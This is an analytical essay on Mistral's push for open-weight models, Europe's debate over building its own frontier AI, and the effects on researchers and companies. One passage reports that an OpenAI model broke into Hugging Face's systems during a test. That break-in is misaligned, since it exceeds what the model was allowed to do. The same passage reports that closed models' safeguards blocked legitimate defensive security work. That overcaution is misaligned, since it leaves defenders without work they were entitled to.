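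In his July LinkedIn post to companies, Mensch warned that providers of closed models were gaining "immense leverage" over their customers (Stan, 2026, *Mistral CEO*). He claimed that these providers force customers to let them keep data, that they learn from what they see, and that they have a history of going after their most successful customers. He advised companies to use open models and open data systems, and to train models on their own data.

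The claim about data has some basis, since Anthropic keeps its customers' Fable data for a time, though it says this is to study jailbreaks. Stan found no evidence in the post for the suggestion that providers use customers' information to choose whom to compete with. She also observed that the argument "conveniently ends at Mistral's products".

Later in July, Mistral signed an open letter with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They asked American policymakers not to impose broad or early restrictions on open-weight models. Begeek's *IA : la bataille qui décidera qui contrôlera les modèles de demain* (2026) reports that the White House had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, a technique called *distillation*, and that officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

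The signatories argued that distillation is often a normal technique and that governments should pursue abuses case by case. They also argued that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. In a recent example, an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked defensive work too, so the staff switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai.

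Researchers in other fields have a related problem. A closed model may refuse to answer a virologist who studies how a pathogen enters cells, because it can't distinguish her from someone planning an attack. With open weights, she could remove the refusals, but so could an attacker.

The letter also addressed science more directly than the post did, calling for more computing power for researchers and public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. Shared datasets would help with the missing training data that Liesenfeld complains about. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceX did not sign the letter.

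The January view doesn't fit easily with the later warnings. If models are like copper, a customer who dislikes one supplier can go to another, so no supplier has immense leverage and no single model is indispensable. Mensch could answer that open models make AI a commodity. A closed provider can't charge much more than the cost of running a model if customers can download a similar one, but it could if open developers fell several years behind. The two positions are then consistent only if open models are similar to closed ones, and the latest index suggests that the best closed models are well ahead on difficult tasks.

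### What Mistral earns from openness

Suppose an insurance company stops using a closed American model and asks Mistral for an alternative. Mistral can earn money in several ways:

- It can run Large 4 for the insurer, at a Mistral list price of $0.70 per million *tokens* (short pieces of text) going in and $2.10 per million coming out.
- If the insurer wants the model on its own computers, the weights are free, but Mistral sells Studio, a product for putting models to work, and Forge, which customers use to adapt models to their own data.
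- If the insurer rents Large 4 from a cloud company, the cloud company needs a licence from Mistral.
- If the insurer prefers a Chinese model, Mistral can run that too. It offers GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash among its featured models.

Mistral earns money unless the insurer downloads a model and does everything else itself. So Mistral benefits from almost any customer who leaves a closed provider, including some who don't choose a Mistral model.

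Mistral's use of Chinese models is also inconsistent. It can host GLM-5.3 because Z.ai published the weights, but a cloud company that wants to host Large 4 first needs an agreement with Mistral. Stock questioned whether companies can trust Chinese open models, suggesting that someone could alter one to leak a company's secrets. Mistral evidently considers that risk manageable in the Chinese models it sells.

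Customers have good reasons of their own to want open weights. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask most for "business continuity", because they worry about losing access to closed models. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had lasted nearly three weeks. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder, told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, that companies that build their cyber defences on an open-weight model needn't fear that its developer will suddenly withdraw it. Price also matters. Goodtech reported that AT&T had doubled its use of open-weight models to 40% within months and that its chief data officer put the savings at 80%.

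Mensch's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong. Most of his case can be checked, including that Anthropic had to suspend two models and that a laboratory with its own copy of Large 3 can still use it. But some claims rest on his word alone, such as the charge that providers pick out their customers as targets. For those, his interest is a good reason to wait for evidence.

Mistral's commercial interests may also help explain why Mensch's campaign has concentrated on publishing weights rather than training methods. Mistral gains when companies publish weights, because it can host or adapt weights from any developer. It would gain much less if they published training methods. The company says it trained Large 4 in the same environment it offers customers through Forge, so its own methods are part of what it sells.

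The best defence of Mistral's restrictions is financial. When Mistral released Large 4, Mensch said that other labs had raised hundreds of billions of dollars to develop equivalent capabilities, while Mistral had raised roughly $6 billion in three years. "Equivalent" overstates Large 4's capabilities, but the funding gap is real. The hosting exception stops big cloud companies from undercutting Mistral with its own model, and income from services such as OCR 4.1 can help pay for the models Mistral gives away.

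OpenAI and Anthropic can defend closed weights in much the same way. But Mistral's compromise is much better for scientists, because its licence mainly restricts cloud companies, whereas a closed model restricts everyone. The missing training data hurts research more than the licence does. Mistral could describe its sources in detail without giving away the model, although that might help competitors and invite claims from copyright holders.

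## Should Europe build its own frontier models? The replies to Mensch

Mensch's op-ed in Le Monde appears to have drawn no direct public reply from scientists, rival companies, French politicians or the newspaper's readers. *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장* (송, 2026) reports that Jordan Bardella, who leads the far-right National Rally, praised Mistral Large 4, saying it had put France back in the AI race, but he did so before the op-ed appeared.

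The CERN agreement attracted more coverage, but journalists mostly retold the press release. The essay "Build or surrender", which Mensch posted on LinkedIn the same day as the op-ed, started more of an argument. Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, wrote a long comment under the LinkedIn post, according to *造，还是投降？* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026), published on a German AI site, agreed with the core of the essay but found the whole debate too narrow.

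Some of the best-known opponents of Mensch's position weren't replying to him. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Jim Hagemann Snabe, who advises the Commission on AI, had set out their views in September, so his op-ed responds to them. The technology writer Jo Caudron and the economist Cristina Caffarra were responding to *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario from June 2026 in which Europe falls behind in AI and its union nearly breaks apart.

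### The LinkedIn essay

Mensch called it "a fundamental mistake" to leave frontier models to the United States and China, Constantin reported. He thinks Europe made the same mistake with the internet, when it built applications and left the platforms to others. European companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year.

He expects dependence on AI to be worse. The internet runs on open protocols, which are rules for exchanging data. Nobody owns these rules and every web host follows them, so a bakery that dislikes its host can move its website elsewhere. But a closed model has an owner, who sets its price, decides how it may be used and chooses which versions stay available. Mensch cited the June suspension of Anthropic's strongest models and stressed that nobody in Europe had made that decision.

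In his view, open models solve only part of the problem. He wrote that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." Anyone can download and inspect these models, but people who don't help build them have no say in what comes next, when, or under which licence.

That sentence goes well beyond the op-ed's complaint about closed companies. A chemist in Lyon who downloads a Chinese open-weight model avoids most of the harms of closed models, because she can keep her copy and modify it. But by the essay's standard, she still depends on others. A reader could therefore accept everything Mensch wrote about science and closed models and still see no need for a *European* developer.

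Mensch also predicted "a regime of economic dependence unprecedented in the history of civilizations", which is an exaggeration. Colonies that couldn't set their own taxes were far more dependent on foreign powers than a continent that rents its software.

On 20 October he returned to the subject on a European Technology Network talk show. He said Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models, and that apps built on American or Chinese models would give it a "big trade balance problem".

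### What the €260 billion covers

Neither Constantin nor Cornelißen gives a source for the €260 billion. The figure is close to a 2025 estimate by Asterès, a French economic consultancy, that Europeans spend about €265 billion a year on American cloud services and software for professional use. Asterès made the estimate for Cigref, an association of large French organisations that use digital technology.

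If Mensch took his figure from there, it covers things like rented servers, databases and office programs. AI models were a very small part of that market in 2025. The figure therefore measures Europe's reliance on American software in general and supports Mensch's argument about AI only as a precedent.

The sum comes to almost €580 for every inhabitant of the European Union, and 虎嗅网 notes that it exceeds the Union's annual budget. But not all of this spending is a loss to Europe. A hospital in Lille that pays for an American database gets the database in return, and a European supplier would have charged for one too. Some of the money also returns to Europe as wages, because American providers employ people and run data centres there. Europe mainly loses the profit, the tax on that profit and the skilled jobs that stay in America. If profit made up a quarter of the price, for example, it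 would come to about €65 billion.

Mistral wants to avoid a repeat by growing quickly. According to Cornelißen, it wants six times as much computing power within a year and will seek new investment to pay for it. Six times the 3,800 processors that trained Large 4 would be about 23,000. This will help Mistral catch up only if its rivals grow more slowly. If they triple their capacity in the same year, for example, Mistral's will double relative to theirs.

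Mensch listed the obstacles when he testified before the National Assembly in May: a lack of investment, administrative hurdles, slow progress on energy and Europe's failure to use public purchasing to build up its industry, according to Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, has warned that Europe's shortage of data centres could grow more than sixfold within ten years, 虎嗅网 reports. Mistral will have to find space for its new processors in the same data-centre market.

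### The case for using AI instead

In her State of the Union address in September, von der Leyen said that Europe can gain enormously from AI without developing frontier technology itself. Snabe argued the same month that Europe should put its effort into productivity. Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI software for lawyers, said that trying to build a competitive frontier laboratory in Europe now is wishful thinking. He considers models a raw material and sees Europe's opportunity in what companies make from them. Legora runs entirely on models it buys and was raising money at a valuation of $8.5 billion.

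Low AI use among European companies supports this view. In 2025, only 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI, according to Eurostat data cited by 虎嗅网. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. If the whole Union reached the Danish level, the number of companies using AI would roughly double, and none would need a better model than those already on sale. A Romanian furniture maker that has never used AI to write a quotation or plan a delivery has much more to gain from starting to use an existing model than from waiting for a slightly better one.

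Caudron adds in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that most people don't need the best model. He compares it to a Ferrari in Paris, where cargo bikes, minibuses and small electric cars are more useful. He points out that last year's model also impressed people when it was new. He wants Europe to stop competing to build the most powerful model and pursue its own long-term goal of making the best use of AI across the economy and society.

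He also argues that trying to catch up would make Europe more dependent on the United States, because it would have to buy American processors and often use American data centres, which remain subject to American law. Mistral, for example, relies on Nvidia's processors. If the United States banned exports, Europe would keep the models it had already trained, but the next one could be very hard to train.

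An opinion piece from VUB, a university in Brussels, goes further and calls it "simply impossible" for Europe to build a model that competes at the top. Its main reason is that improvement in the best models is self-reinforcing. If a model helps its developers write code and run experiments, the company with the best model also builds the next one fastest.

"Impossible" is too strong, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders on many tests despite American restrictions on the chips they can buy. Mistral has also improved quickly. Large 3 scored 9 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in early October, and Large 4, released ten months after Large 3, scored 38.4. But China has a single large market, many engineers and investors willing to lose money for years. 虎嗅网 argues that Europe can't match that combination.

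The case for using AI is convincing for most of the economy but weaker for research. When Politico asked Junestrand whether getting the newest models later than American companies puts European ones at a disadvantage, he said that of course it does. Caudron's claim that the previous model will do applies to the "vast majority" of tasks, such as translating a letter. A mathematical problem that only the newest model can solve is an exception. The mathematician working on it already uses AI every day, so a policy of wider adoption does little for her.

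Caudron also thinks that no superpower could use its lead in AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order. That may be true of the most extreme uses, but a government can evidently use this power on a smaller scale. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, and the models stayed offline for 18 days without the world order collapsing.

Europe doesn't have to choose between the two. CSDS's *The AI Storm* (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels research centre, recommends putting industrial strengths first while still investing at every level to reduce dependence. The Commission is already doing some of both. In June it chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. 虎嗅网 sees a contradiction between this project and von der Leyen's speech,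 but they are compatible because a model can serve Maltese or Estonian speakers well without being a frontier model.

### Who keeps the gains

Jarek Kutylowski, the chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, agrees with Mensch. He told Politico that "we need our own models" and the rest of the value chain, because otherwise much of the value will go to others. He gave the example of software companies, which now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. Without European models, that money goes to the United States.

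Suppose a company in Hamburg spends €1 million a year on engineers. It moves €100,000 of that to an American model, and its smaller team now produces work that would once have cost €1.3 million. Europe has sent €100,000 abroad, but the company is €300,000 better off. So far this supports von der Leyen. If the provider then raises its price to €350,000, the company's gain falls to €50,000 and the provider takes most of the benefit.

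Kutylowski's argument therefore depends mainly on whether providers can raise their prices that far. They can't if customers can switch to a similar model, whether it comes from Paris or Beijing.

Caffarra (2026) worries about what providers could learn as well as what they could charge. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, she attacks the idea that Europe should combine its industrial data with American frontier models and expect a fair share of the proceeds. If a machine-tool maker adapts another company's model using 20 years of records on how its drills wear out, the model's owner may be able to offer that knowledge to competitors. Caffarra thinks Europe would become as dependent in its factories as it already is in the cloud. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, her November version of the argument, she objects above all to the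 suggestion that Europe should pay almost any price for access.

A contract could prevent some of this, for instance by forbidding the provider to reuse the records. Caffarra doubts that contracts are enough when one side controls the technology. The same question applies to partnerships within Europe. CERN and Mistral, for example, have not announced who will own their physics model.

Sitzmann's comment under the essay is the closest thing to a scientist's reply to Mensch. He argued that young researchers learn how the technology works at a basic level in frontier laboratories, and that people who leave these laboratories found new companies. Europe would get this benefit only if it had its own frontier laboratories. He added that robots need the same infrastructure and insights as language models, so a continent that gives up language models also loses its independence in the rest of AI.

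Mistral's history counts against the word "only", since its founders learned their trade in the Paris branches of foreign companies. 虎嗅网 answers that a foreign parent can close a branch at any time, and that the most valuable skills, such as rescuing a failing training run, rarely appear in papers. This is a good reason for some large-scale training to take place in Europe, but people can learn those skills at a laboratory several months behind the best.

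### Ecosia's move to Chinese models

Europeans could also run open-weight models built by others, as Caudron recommends. The experience of Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, seems to show that this works. In an interview that Politico published on 6 October, nine days before the op-ed, Ecosia's founder and chief executive, Christian Kroll, said that the company was replacing Mistral with a group of open-weight models, including the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and that this had roughly halved its costs while improving quality. TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026) was among the many reports that repeated his claim.

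Ecosia had switched from OpenAI to Mistral less than five months earlier. In May, Ecosia's *Our AI just got even better* praised its new European provider's model for using far fewer resources than mainstream ones. By October, Kroll was complaining of overloaded servers and said Ecosia had been too big a customer for Mistral. He considered Mistral's models a year behind the competition.

Halved costs are plausible, but Kroll's word is the only evidence for them. As 송 points out, Politico published no earlier costs, bills or test results. Ecosia had also been using Mistral's small models, with Mistral Small 3.2 summarizing search results and Mistral Small 4 running its chat, according to its help page. Kroll's disappointment is therefore weak evidence about Large 4, which Mistral released the day the interview came out. Mistral co-founder Guillaume Lample had invited people to test the new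 model at a press conference the day before.

TechNode's headline is also misleading, because Mistral Small is an open-weight model. Ecosia's new supplier, the German company Melious, could have run Mistral Small as it runs the Chinese models. The overloaded servers were a fault in Mistral's service rather than its models, so at least part of the improvement may come from changing the host.

A customer who moves from Large 4 to a Chinese model won't necessarily save money. Artificial Analysis calculated that a task from its index costs $1.13 to run on Large 4, about $2 on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, and $0.27 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

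Kroll gave two other reasons. He questioned whether France's reliance on nuclear power fits Ecosia's environmental goals, and he said Mistral isn't truly sovereign because it depends on foreign investors, including Samsung and Nvidia. Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, thought the nuclear objection took some nerve from a German company, given Germany's own energy mix. It is also an odd objection from a company that campaigns on the climate, since nuclear power produces very little carbon dioxide.

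Kroll's case for leaving a French company over its foreign investors and then choosing Chinese models makes sense if sovereignty means control over the copy in use. Melious runs the models on servers in eight EU countries and says that the data stay in Europe. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, can't switch those copies off or raise their price.

### How far other people's open models can protect Europe

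Controlling a copy of a current open-weight model doesn't guarantee access to later ones. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, counted seven Chinese models at the top of its list of ten open-weight models and warned that Europe could quickly come to depend on them. The developers might start keeping their best models closed, or the EU might ban Chinese models from hospitals and power grids. Resilience Media reported that Meta, an American company, also released an open-weight model in August 2026, but Meta could change its policy too.

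If everyone outside Europe stopped publishing weights tomorrow, European users would keep the models they have, which in September were about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. A year later, those models would be more than 16 months behind, unless somebody in Europe could train something better. This is the strongest reason to take Mensch's sentence about dependence seriously. Europe might manage for that year, but it couldn't train a good model in that time if nobody there knew how.

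虎嗅网 compares the problem to satellite navigation. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made GPS less accurate for civilians. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though GPS was free. Galileo arrived late, cost more than planned and failed for several days in 2019, but it lets Europe refuse bad terms. Similarly, Mistral might be useful as a substitute even if it never reaches first place.

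The comparison with satellite navigation supports building a backup but understates the cost. A navigation satellite stays useful for many years, while a model falls behind within months, so Europe would have to keep paying for new ones. The backup also has to be good enough for people to switch to it, and Large 4 is still far behind the best closed models.

虎嗅网 guesses that Mistral is worth far more than €3 billion a year to Europe because it lowers prices and risk. A 5% cut in AI prices would save that much only if Europe spent more than €60 billion a year on AI. Chinese open-weight models already push prices down, whether or not Mistral exists, so Mistral's additional value is mostly as insurance against losing access to foreign models.

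Cornelißen thinks that even this insurance covers less than it seems to. For a company in Cologne, he writes, a model from Paris belongs to somebody else just as one from San Francisco does, though European law applies to the Paris model. He suggests that users ask what it would cost them to leave their supplier. Ecosia changed suppliers twice in under five months, so the cost can be fairly low for a search engine.

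### What this means for a European laboratory

If Europe follows von der Leyen and Junestrand, a group developing battery materials in Turin, for example, would rent the best closed model available and start using it this week. Public money that might have gone to a frontier developer can pay for access instead. At €200 a month each, subscriptions for 100,000 researchers would cost €240 million a year, so €1 billion would last just over four years. However, the group would lose access to the model if another government ordered a suspension.

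Under Caudron's plan, the group would use an open-weight model at a public computing centre, and nobody could withdraw that copy. The group would probably notice little difference when reading papers and writing analysis programs. It would lose more if it were looking for a new theory of why batteries age and a rival in Boston had a much better model.

Mensch's plan offers the group little at present, because stronger open-weight models are already available from China. The group would benefit later if Mistral caught up or the other suppliers stopped releasing their weights. For now, it should hope that governments don't take the money for a frontier developer out of research budgets, because a better model can't replace the furnace the group uses to make its samples.

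The Turin chemists don't need to wait for Europe to decide. Cornelißen advises companies to keep their prompts and tests independent of any provider and to choose a replacement in advance, and a laboratory can do the same. The chemists could collect 50 questions with known answers from past projects. They could use the best closed model for their hardest problems and keep an open-weight one in reserve. If they lost access to the closed model, they could run the questions on the open-weight one and know within a few days which parts of their work it could take over.

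As a public alternative to supporting Mistral, the European think tank CFG proposes that governments build a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models. It would face the same shortages of money, electricity and processors as Mistral, and governments may be slower than a company to agree on what to build. But it wouldn't have to protect a business that sells models, so it could publish its training data and methods as well as its weights. Neither Mistral nor the American companies currently offer scientists all of these for their best models.
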